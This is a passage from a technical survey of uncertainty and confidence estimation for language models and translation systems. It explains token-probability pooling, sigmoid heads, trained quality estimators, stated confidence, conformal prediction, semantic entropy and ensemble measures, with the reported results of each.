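A low ECE can hide poor ranking. Suppose an instruction-tuned model gives every answer a confidence of 0.98. On an easy set where it gets 97% right, the ECE is 0.01, but the scores don't help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong. On a hard set where it gets 50% right, the ECE rises to 0.48 only because the accuracy is lower. In the experiment, the ECE was much higher on the mathematics and graduate-level science questions than on factual recall. Müller and colleagues therefore show the distribution of the scores next to each ECE.

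The instruction-tuned Mistral models were a clear exception. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3 and the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept their probability spread over several letters, and were about as well calibrated as the base models or better. They compared several options in their written reasoning before choosing one, which made the reasoning much longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral settled on one option early, and their probability became concentrated on it.

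Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods cause the difference, but the developers don't publish enough detail to test this. The result for Magistral is less certain than the others. Magistral often failed to finish its reasoning, so the researchers cut the reasoning off and added a sentence telling the model to answer with one letter. Its probabilities might have been different if it had reached its own conclusion.

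The researchers conclude that recalibration can't fix a polarized score, because methods such as temperature scaling only work if the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones. They argue that very large gaps between raw scores are mostly noise. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the collapse. They judged the scores mainly by calibration plots, which put 0.991 and 0.99999 in the same bin and so can't show whether answers scored 0.99999 are right more often. They reported the AUROC, which would show this, but chose not to use it as a criterion.

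Other results suggest that token probabilities don't always stop ranking answers well after instruction tuning. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Llama 3.3 70B, which Müller and colleagues also tested, had an AUROC of 0.81 for its one-sentence answers to single-answer questions. The answer format may explain the difference, since a sentence has many tokens whose probabilities can vary and a letter has only one. A team that relies on letter probabilities can check how well they rank its own model's answers by computing the AUROC on a few hundred graded answers. The log-odds between the top two letters are a better score for this test than the probabilities, because they still separate answers whose probabilities all round to 1.

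## Better scores from a single pass

The average token probability can be low because the model doesn't know the answer or because it has several good wordings to choose from. A single pass produces more than the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and some researchers use this extra output to raise the scores of tokens that split their probability with synonyms. Others replace the softmax so that synonyms don't have to split probability. Still others train a second model to grade translations, or ask the language model how confident it is.

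### Pooling the likely tokens

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, began with examples from Whisper, a speech model that can transcribe a recording or translate it into English. At one step of a translation from Vietnamese, Whisper split its probability among a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been acceptable. At another step it gave every token a low probability and wrote "raccoons" where the right word was "giraffes". Annotators then judged which of the top tokens at each step were acceptable, and usually found one in transcription and more than one in translation.

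Their method, BoostedProb, gives a token credit for the whole group of likely tokens it belongs to:

1. Sort the vocabulary at each step from most to least probable, so that $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \ldots$
2. Mark every significant drop, meaning a position $i$ where $p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)} > \max(0.3\, p_{(i)},\ 0.005)$.
3. Find the last significant drop. The tokens above it are the dominant tokens.
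4. If the given token is dominant, score it with the total probability of all the dominant tokens. Otherwise, score it with its own probability.

The sequence score is the average of the token scores. In the invented translation "I will begin", "start" had a probability of 0.50 and "begin" 0.45. Suppose that, at every position, no token other than the given one and its most probable alternative has a probability above 0.005. The drop from 0.50 to 0.45 is too small to count, but the drop after 0.45 counts, so both verbs are dominant and "begin" scores 0.95. The average over the four tokens rises from 0.79 to 0.96.

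That correction is right for "Je vais commencer" but wrong for "Je serai titulaire", where "begin" is a mistake. The probabilities were the same in both cases, so "begin" scores 0.95 either way. Pooling helps only when the model divides its probability among good candidates. Using the last significant drop instead of the largest adds another risk. A rival with 0.03 behind a first choice with 0.95 counts as dominant, so a wrong word with a probability of 0.03 would score 0.98. This can happen when scoring text from another system, but not with greedy output.

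Across 16 combinations of model and test set, the average correlation with automatic quality scores was 0.286 for the pooled score, 0.221 for entropy and 0.092 for the raw probability. Some of the pooled score's gain over the raw probability may have nothing to do with synonyms. Dinh and Niehues average the pooled scores across tokens but don't state how they combine the raw probabilities. They may multiply them. For DeltaLM, a translation model, the raw probability's correlation on an English–German test set is 0.165, and their 2026 paper, which multiplies token scores, reports the same figure for the softmax. If the raw score is a product, it penalises long translations, and averaging alone would have improved it. The smaller lead over entropy is probably a fairer measure of what pooling adds.

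The gains were also uneven. Pooling reached at least 0.24 in every translation test, but for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model it reached only 0.004 on summaries and 0.006 on grade-school mathematics. The quality scores for those two tasks came from BARTScore, an automatic measure that nobody had validated for ranking confidence scores, which may explain the low figures. When Dinh and Niehues ran Whisper in five sizes, pooling worked better as the translations improved, and for very weak versions it did worse than the raw probability. A weak model often spreads its probability over wrong tokens, and pooling then gives those mistakes higher scores. Dinh and Niehues recommend scoring a weak model's output with a stronger one.

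The results were more modest when compared with human ratings. Two translation models scored the output of the best and worst systems in a 2022 evaluation by teacher forcing. For English–German, the average correlation with the ratings rose from 0.070 with raw probabilities to 0.173 with pooling, and for Chinese–English from 0.182 to 0.238. A model trained on human ratings reached 0.328 and 0.385.

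### Pooling tokens of like meaning

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, pool tokens by meaning rather than by probability. They cluster the vocabulary once, in advance, by grouping tokens with similar embeddings. At each step they add up the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's cluster, plus those of any tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows. If the answer continues with "television", then "tele" and "televis" count too, because a model can spell the same word with different tokens.

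With $C_t$ as the set of tokens pooled at step $t$, the uncertainty of the answer is

$$U = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in C_t} p_t(v)$$

They tested this on short factual questions from three datasets, using six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.794 on Natural Questions, from 0.718 to 0.745 on WebQuestions and from 0.873 to 0.889 on TriviaQA. The gains were small but appeared for every model on every dataset. The extra computing time was 98% lower than for a method that has a second model compare the meanings of alternative tokens.

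The clusters don't depend on context, so a word with two meanings may be grouped with tokens that fit only one of them. Cao and colleagues expect the model to give unsuitable tokens very little probability, which would limit the error. That doesn't help with the footballer's sentence, where the model itself is unsure. "Begin" and "start" are likely to share a cluster regardless of the French source. The method also needs the model's embeddings, which commercial services rarely provide, and its scores aren't calibrated.

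### A separate score for every token

Pooling repairs the softmax probabilities afterwards. Stahlberg and Kumar had already removed the softmax in 2022. Their models pass each token's raw score through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other tokens. Several tokens can then be close to 1 at once. For a reference token $y$, the loss at one step is

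$$L = -\ln \sigma(z_y) - \alpha \sum_{w \ne y} \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(z_w)\bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly training pushes down every token other than the reference. The earlier training set has "begin" in three examples and "start" in one. With $\alpha = 1$, the best score for "start" is still 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.63, and the best score for "begin" is 0.94.

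Stahlberg and Kumar were trying to improve translation rather than measure confidence. Their method raised BLEU by 1% to 9% in six translation directions. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the most probable German–English output was also a sensible translation. Exact search, which finds that output, got a BLEU of 39.1, compared with 23.7 for the softmax model.

The Sigmoid Head, which Dinh and Niehues published in January 2026, applies the idea to confidence. It is an extra output layer on top of a finished model. The original layer still writes the text, and the new layer reads the same internal state and gives every token a score $s_t(v)$ through a sigmoid. Dinh and Niehues train only the new layer, on the same data as the model's last training stage, with the loss

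$$L_t = -\ln s_t(y_t) - \sum_{v \in N_t} \ln\bigl(1 - s_t(v)\bigr)$$

Here $N_t$ is a set of ten randomly drawn tokens, mostly common ones, that serve as examples of wrong answers. It never includes the reference or a dominant token, as identified by the same drop rule as in BoostedProb. In the small training set, "start" is now a correct answer once and is left out of the wrong answers the other three times. Nothing pulls its score down, so "begin" and "start" can both approach 1. The score for the output is the product of the token scores.

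Leaving likely synonyms out of the wrong answers used in training is essential. For DeltaLM on web text, the head's score correlated with quality at 0.142 when the wrong answers were common tokens, about the same as the softmax at 0.131. Excluding the dominant tokens raised the correlation to 0.394. When the wrong answers were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, most were so obviously wrong that the head learned little and gave nearly every output a score close to 1.

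The exclusion has a drawback because it depends on which tokens the original model rates as likely. If that model splits its probability between a right and a wrong translation, both are dominant, and training never uses the wrong one as a negative example at that step. The head can learn that the word is wrong only from examples where the original model favored the right translation more strongly.

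The table compares correlations with quality. COMET Kiwi is a separate model, trained on human ratings, that takes only the source and the translation as input. Tower is a seven-billion-parameter translation model, and OLMo is a one-billion-parameter general model.

| Scoring model and text | Quality measured by | Softmax | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head | COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, own English–German output | XCOMET | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.586 | 0.722 |
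| DeltaLM, own English–German output | XCOMET | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.515 | 0.634 |
| Tower, own output, average of nine languages | XCOMET | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.482 | 0.560 |
| OLMo, own output, average of two languages | XCOMET | 0.202 | 0.453 | 0.639 | 0.601 |
| Tower, other systems' output, average of four languages | People | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Tower, other systems' biomedical output, average of seven languages | People | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

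Across all 15 tests on a model's own output, the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.21 for the softmax, from 0.38 to 0.67 for the Sigmoid Head and from 0.50 to 0.72 for COMET Kiwi. The quality scores came from XCOMET, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, rather than from human raters. XCOMET belongs to the same family as COMET Kiwi, so the two probably share some errors, which would inflate COMET Kiwi's correlations.

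XCOMET also makes mistakes. *REBEAL* (2026) describes a test that corrupts human references and checks whether a metric detects the change. A large version of XCOMET, which was among the best metrics tested, gave the corrupted text the higher score in 27% of cases when the corruption swapped a name.

On general text, correlations with human ratings are all much lower. By the formula for pairs, the Sigmoid Head's 0.217 means it orders two translations correctly about 57% of the time, compared with about 62% for COMET Kiwi's 0.377. But on biomedical text, the Sigmoid Head beat COMET Kiwi in all seven languages. BoostedProb, which needs no training, did almost as well overall there as the Sigmoid Head and was slightly ahead in three of the languages.

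On other tasks, much of the improvement is a matter of scale. Dinh and Niehues measured these with binary cross-entropy, a loss that averages $-\ln s$ over right outputs and $-\ln(1-s)$ over wrong ones, where $s$ is the confidence score. On grade-school mathematics, OLMo's softmax had a loss of 12.8 and its Sigmoid Head 0.64. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the losses were 9.4 and 1.70. Giving every output a score of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.69 on both. The products of softmax probabilities are far too close to zero, and the head largely corrects that, but these results are little evidence that it can pick out the wrong answers.

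The new layer adds 1.9% to Tower's parameters and 21% to OLMo's, because the output layer makes up a larger share of a small model with a large vocabulary. Scoring takes hardly any extra time. The main obstacle is that training the new layer requires access to the model's weights and preferably its training data.

### Models trained on human ratings

Where many human ratings exist, as in translation, developers can train a model to predict them. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, describe how COMET, the parent of the family, learns. A pretrained multilingual language model turns the source, the translation and, if there is one, the reference into lists of numbers. A small network on top converts these into a score $\hat{y}$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error against the human ratings $y$:

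$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

COMET learns first from ratings of overall quality and then from a smaller set of MQM annotations. Raters use the scale differently, so researchers standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. A 90 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does an 80 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. Zouhar and colleagues found that training on unstandardised MQM scores was very unstable.

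A rating-based model can also use token probabilities. In *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) gave such a model three extra inputs: the mean of the translation's token log-probabilities, their standard deviation and the ratio of the two. The correlation with human ratings rose for five of the six language pairs that Fomicheva and colleagues had rated, for example from 0.637 to 0.670 for Sinhala–English, and fell from 0.442 to 0.432 for English–German. The token probabilities therefore contain some information that a model reading only the two texts misses.

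Trained estimators are weaker on unfamiliar text. Zouhar and colleagues had medical linguists make about 25,000 MQM judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. Of the biomedical segments, 72% had no errors, compared with 45% in the usual evaluation data, but those with errors lost an average of 7.6 points rather than 4.1. The trained metrics' advantage over word-overlap metrics such as BLEU was much smaller on the biomedical text, and sometimes they did worse. Metrics that use a pretrained model without learning from ratings showed no such loss.

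To find the cause, they trained the underlying language model on biomedical text. This didn't help COMET, so its weak point was the set of ratings it had learned from. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised its rank correlation with human judgement from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. A team that works with a specialized kind of text can therefore get much of the benefit from about a thousand ratings, if it can pay qualified people to make them.

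Zouhar and colleagues still found COMET the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms. Their COMET used a reference translation, which COMET Kiwi doesn't, and they compared it with metrics that predate the Sigmoid Head and BoostedProb. These differences may explain why their result seems to contradict the last row of the table.

Some failures affect particular kinds of error or writing:

- *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) reports that COMET Kiwi preferred the correct English–Greek translation to a faulty one in 94.5% of 1,850 pairs. For wrong dates and times the figure was only 72%, and general-purpose embedding models got at least 93% of those right.
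- On social-media posts, according to *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), COMET Kiwi's average score rose from 0.532 to 0.569 as the errors became more severe.
- For memes translated from Russian into English, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found that three leading estimators agreed with a human judge about as well as chance, or worse.

The social-media and meme results both arise because the estimators give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source, which works badly for slang and jokes. Dankers and colleagues found that token probabilities were also highest for word-for-word references. A translation may therefore score well on both a trained estimator and its own token probabilities simply because it is literal, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation that the translation is good.

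### Asking the model how sure it is

A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which needs no access to its probabilities. Synonyms don't have to compete in this case, because the model can call both "begin" and "start" correct. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, June 2026) tested how well this works in translation, using two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Both were included in a 2024 evaluation in which people marked the errors in translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian.

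They tried five prompts. One asked the model to list the parts of the translation it wasn't confident about. The other four asked about one word or token at a time, and asked for either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They asked in a separate prompt and didn't reveal that the model had written the translation, since models tend to trust their own text. For each method, they used 100 sentences per language to choose the threshold for flagging an error, then tested it on 534 others.

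| Method | F1 for finding errors, Aya 23 | F1, Llama 3 | ECE, Aya 23 | ECE, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
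| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

All the methods beat random flagging, but none finds errors well. An F1 of 0.17, for example, could mean flagging 120 of 1,000 tokens and catching 15 of the 60 that are wrong. Labels were better calibrated than numbers, perhaps because the models hardly used the numerical scale. Every number was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of Aya 23's numbers for words were multiples of 0.2. Calibration error is a poor guide to usefulness here because so few tokens were wrong. Random flagging at the true error rate has an F1 roughly equal to that rate, so its F1 implies that only about 4% to 6% of the tokens were wrong. A constant confidence of 0.95 would therefore look almost perfectly calibrated, though it couldn't distinguish right tokens from wrong ones.

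Stated confidence and token probability were nearly unrelated, with average rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.16. Since each helps detect some errors, combining them might work better than using either alone. But asking about every word separately takes 30 more prompts for a 30-word translation.

How well a model judges its own output depends heavily on the quality of the model. In Dinh and Niehues's comparison, Tower's judgement of its own translations had a correlation of 0.293 with quality, and OLMo's had 0.093. The correlations for Sigmoid Heads were 0.468 and 0.606, respectively. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were a good guide to whether its short factual answers were correct. Aya 23 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and current models may judge translations much better.

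### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a margin of error. Conformal prediction adds one to almost any of them, using a set of translations that people have already rated. Suppose that a model predicts ratings from 0 to 100, and that a user accepts an error rate of $\alpha$:

1. Take $n$ rated translations that played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, compute the miss, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual rating.
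3. Sort the misses and take the $k$th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new translation, report the predicted rating plus or minus that miss.

With nine rated translations and $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is 8. If the misses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12 and 20, the eighth smallest is 12. The interval for a new translation with a predicted rating of 70 is then 58 to 82.

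If the data are exchangeable, meaning that the ten translations (nine old and one new) are equally likely to have come in any order, then the new miss is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and in those cases the interval contains the true rating. In general, when there are no ties, the interval has a chance between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$ of containing the true rating. This holds however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions make the intervals wide.

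Users can give doubtful translations wider intervals by dividing each miss by an uncertainty estimate $\delta$ before sorting, then multiplying the resulting cutoff by the new translation's $\delta$. A token-based score could supply $\delta$. In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) tested several other estimates with COMET on 16 language pairs, aiming for 90% coverage. Before conformal prediction, the intervals from Monte Carlo dropout covered 23.8% of the human ratings. Conformal prediction made them eight times as wide and raised coverage to 90.0%.

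The intervals then averaged 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations of a rater's scores in width, depending on the estimate. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an interval that ignored the translation would need to be about 3.3 standard deviations wide to cover 90% of them. Coverage of 90% is therefore easy to guarantee, and in this case the intervals give the user little information beyond the usual range of translation quality.

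The guarantee also holds only on average over translations. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 translations are easy and their intervals cover the true rating 98% of the time, while the intervals for the other 100, which are hard, cover it 18% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, as guaranteed, but the intervals for hard translations miss the true rating 82% of the time.

Zerva and Martins found this kind of imbalance in their data. With dropout, coverage ranged from 81% for Tamil–English to 98% for English–Chinese. Coverage fell below 50% for the translations that people rated worst (at least 1.5 standard deviations below average), which are the ones a confidence score is most needed to detect.

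Computing a separate $k$th miss for each language pair fixed the first problem, bringing coverage for every pair to between 88% and 92%. This doesn't work well for bad translations, because no one knows in advance which ones are bad. Zerva and Martins had to group new translations by predicted quality instead, which raised coverage for the worst translations but left it far below 90%.

Exchangeability fails when the new text differs in kind from the rated text. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, confirmed that his conformal method depends on exchangeability. A team that calibrates on news articles and then translates medical leaflets loses the guarantee, even though the intervals look the same as before.

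Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to single tokens, building a set of next tokens large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that nobody can measure the coverage of such sets in free generation. The test instead uses teacher forcing, which feeds the reference tokens into the decoder, and checks whether each set contains the next reference token. The measured coverage therefore applies to prefixes that people wrote. Even for those prefixes, it is a per-token figure. If each set had a 90% chance of containing the right token, independently of the others, all 20 sets in a 20-token sentence would contain their right tokens only 12% of the time.

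## Scores from several outputs

Each score described so far is computed from a single output. Researchers can instead have the model answer the same input several times and measure how far the answers agree. This takes much more computing, but it lets them group answers that mean the same thing, so that probability is no longer split among different wordings of a correct answer.

### Entropy over whole outputs

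Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. The same formula applies to complete outputs:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible outputs of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, estimate it from $S$ outputs sampled from the model:

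$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{T_s} \ln p(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

Here $T_s$ is the number of tokens in output $s$. With one output, the estimate is the negative mean log-probability, so the ordinary sequence score is, up to sign, a one-sample estimate of entropy per token. More samples improve the estimate, but it still includes the model's uncertainty about wording.

### Ten answers to one question

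When answers are short, the same ones recur, and counting them is enough. Suppose someone asks a model ten times which French city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and it gives these invented answers:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 3 |
| "It was Paris" | 2 |
| "The host was Paris" | 2 |
| "Lyon" | 2 |
| "Nice" | 1 |

The entropy over the five wordings is

$$-(0.3 \ln 0.3 + 3 \times 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 1.56$$

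These entropies use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Grouping the answers by city gives three groups with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.80. The other 0.76 nats of the entropy over wordings come from the choice among three ways of saying Paris, which has no bearing on whether Paris is right. If the five wordings had named five different cities, the entropy over wordings and the entropy over meanings would both be 1.56.

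The entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed grouping sampled answers this way in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations in 2024. They treat two answers as equivalent if a second model judges that each entails the other.

Semantic entropy is computed for each question rather than each answer, so it is 0.80 whether the user received "Paris" or "Nice". Answer agreement, the share of samples that agree with a given answer, is 0.7 for Paris and 0.1 for Nice. Because it lies between 0 and 1, researchers can compare it with accuracy to test its calibration.

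### Disagreement between translations

Counting identical outputs doesn't work for translation. For almost half of the English sentences that Eikema and Aziz translated into German, all 1,000 samples were different. Ten samples for any of these sentences would give an entropy over wordings of $\ln 10 = 2.30$, the highest possible value, whether the translations were good or bad.

Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, measured partial agreement instead. They translated each sentence ten times with Monte Carlo dropout, so each translation came from a slightly different model. They then compared every translation with every other using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

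$$\text{BLEUVar} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl(1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)\bigr)^2$$

The system returns the translation that overlaps most with the others. BLEUVar is based on BLEU, which doesn't account for meaning, so replacing "begin" with "start" adds as much disagreement as replacing it with "cancel".

Their clearest result came from feeding Dutch sentences to a German–English model. Dutch shares many words with German, but the model had not been trained on any Dutch. BLEUVar separated 3,000 German sentences from 3,000 Dutch ones almost completely, while the probabilities of the translations separated them much less well. The average BLEUVar, multiplied by 10,000, was between about 1,500 and 2,800 for German, depending on sentence length, and between 4,800 and 7,000 for Dutch. For one Dutch sentence about debtor countries, the model produced several different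 nonsensical translations, with fragments such as "rival" repeated many times.

BLEUVar also beat the single-pass score when the model had little training data, or when researchers trained it on news commentary and tested it on parliamentary proceedings. On familiar text, with 4.6 million training pairs, the ordinary beam-search score did as well or slightly better. These tests measured quality with BLEU, which favours BLEUVar because a sentence with many good translations tends to have both a high BLEUVar and a low BLEU against its reference.

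### Several models scoring one text

Sampling from one model shows how widely it spreads its probability, but not whether the spread comes from gaps in what the model has learned or from there being many valid ways to word the output. An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, can help to separate these two causes.

Suppose two models each choose between "begin" and "start". Averaged over the models, both words have a probability of 0.5 in either of these cases:

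| Case | Model A, "begin" | Model B, "begin" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept either word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each model is sure of a different word | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The entropy of the averaged distribution is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' own entropies estimates the uncertainty that belongs to the task, which Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty. The difference is the mutual information between the output and the choice of model, and it measures knowledge uncertainty. For $M$ models,

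$$I = H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

The reasoning is that models with enough data should all learn the same split between two good synonyms, whereas models without enough data split the probability in different ways. The separation isn't perfect. If none of the models has learned how to translate the footballer's "Je serai titulaire", they may all split their probability evenly between "begin" and "start", and the difference is then zero although one word is wrong.

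Computing the mutual information for whole outputs requires samples from every model. Malinin and Gales propose a cheaper measure, reverse mutual information, for which each model only scores text that the ensemble has already written. For a single output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the estimate is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\left(\ln \bar{p}(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_m(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the ensemble's probability. This is a teacher-forced pass through each model. In the example, the single token "begin" gives $R = 0$ when both models assign 0.5, and $R = 1.61$ when they assign 0.99 and 0.01.

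Malinin and Gales tested these measures with ten transformers trained from different random initializations. They checked whether the measures assigned higher uncertainty to English–German translations of unfamiliar input than to translations of ordinary news. The table gives the AUROC, where a value below 0.5 means the unfamiliar input tended to get lower uncertainty than the news.

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information | BLEU disagreement between models |
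|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| English with its words shuffled | 0.827 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 | 0.468 |

Total uncertainty failed to flag French sentences because the models copied them into the output with high confidence, as Ott and colleagues' models did with English. Copying probably also explains why BLEU disagreement failed here, although it worked on Dutch for Xiao and colleagues. Models that all copy the same French sentence agree, whereas the Dutch sentences led to different nonsense each time. Reverse mutual information worked better because the models gave the copy different probabilities even when they wrote the same text.

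The best score for finding poor translations of ordinary news was instead the mean log-probability of the ensemble's translation, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.458, compared with 0.289 for the best disagreement measure. A model's lack of knowledge is only one cause of poor translations, since a hard or ambiguous sentence can make every model fail in the same way. Malinin and Gales ranked the translations by sentence BLEU, which they acknowledge gives lower scores to good translations with unusual wording, so the figures are rough.

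Running ten models takes about ten times as much compute as running one. Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, trained one model to match an ensemble's averaged token probabilities on reference prefixes. For English–German, the average ECE was 3.70 for single models, 1.02 for an ensemble of seven, and 1.05 for the distilled model, which takes only as much compute to run as a single model. BLEU rose from 27.10 to 28.67 with the ensemble and 28.32 with the distilled model.

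The imitator learns only the seven models' average, so it can't show where they disagreed. The effect of ensembling also depends on how the models were trained. Ensembling models trained with label smoothing raised ECE from 3.47 to 6.81. Reich and colleagues found that these models were already underconfident in their top predictions, and averaging increased the underconfidence.

### Why training on tokens can calibrate meanings

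Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are often well calibrated over groups of answers with the same meaning, even though they are trained only to predict tokens.

They define a function $B$ that assigns each output to a group, such as all the answers that name Paris. The probability of group $k$ is the total for its members:

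$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, B(y) = k} p(y \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely group.

Suppose that, among questions with a confidence of 0.7, the most likely group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the top group by 0.6/0.7, and of every other answer by 0.4/0.3, would lower the model's confidence to 0.6. The relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It was Paris" would stay the same. The average training loss on these questions would fall by

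$$\bigl(-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3\bigr) - \bigl(-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4\bigr) = 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its token loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

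The condition for calibration is thus that the adjustment is easy to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over the tokens. If the adjustment multiplies the odds of the top group by a factor $f$, the new probability of a next token $v$ is

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,\bigl[1 + (f - 1)\, g(v)\bigr]$$

where $g(v)$ is the chance that the answer ends up in the top group if the next token is $v$. Lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 needs $f = 0.64$. An opening token that always leads to Paris is multiplied by 0.64, one that leads there half the time by 0.82, and one that never does by 1, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The model therefore needs an estimate of where its answer is heading before it has written it. It doesn't need to know the right answer, only how often it would give each answer itself.

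This condition is realistic for a question about a capital city. When a model solves a hard mathematics problem step by step, it usually can't predict its final answer before doing the work. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, which answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or with chain-of-thought reasoning. They fine-tuned a small add-on for each model to predict the distribution of its final answers directly from the question. The add-on did badly on chain-of-thought answers and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and the original models were also poorly calibrated in those cases.

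### Where that calibration breaks

The main experiment covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and two of the question sets were factual and two mathematical. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and grouped them. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones.

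Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. The theory allows for this because it relies on the pretraining loss, which training on rewards or preferences replaces. The base version of a Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained to prefer some answers over others, which supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on examples keeps the pretraining loss, so instruction tuning does not necessarily destroy calibration.

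Chain-of-thought reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often well short of unanimous. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition-style problems.

These results come from questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on questions designed around common misconceptions, where a model trained on human writing may repeat a popular mistake.

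### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues, whose first experiment showed that instruction tuning often pushes answer-letter probabilities close to 1, ran a second experiment on long answers. They had 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models write 685,000 responses to questions in science and mathematics. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared four ways of estimating confidence on the same responses:

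- Stated confidence was high for most instruction-tuned models whether they were right or wrong, though OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hard sets.
- P(True) asks the model to label its own answer true or false and uses the probability of "true". This was close to 1 for many models, so it had the same problem as the answer letters.
- Claim-conditioned probability has a second model sort the alternatives to each token by whether they would change the meaning, then multiplies the resulting token confidences together.
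- Answer agreement is the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion.

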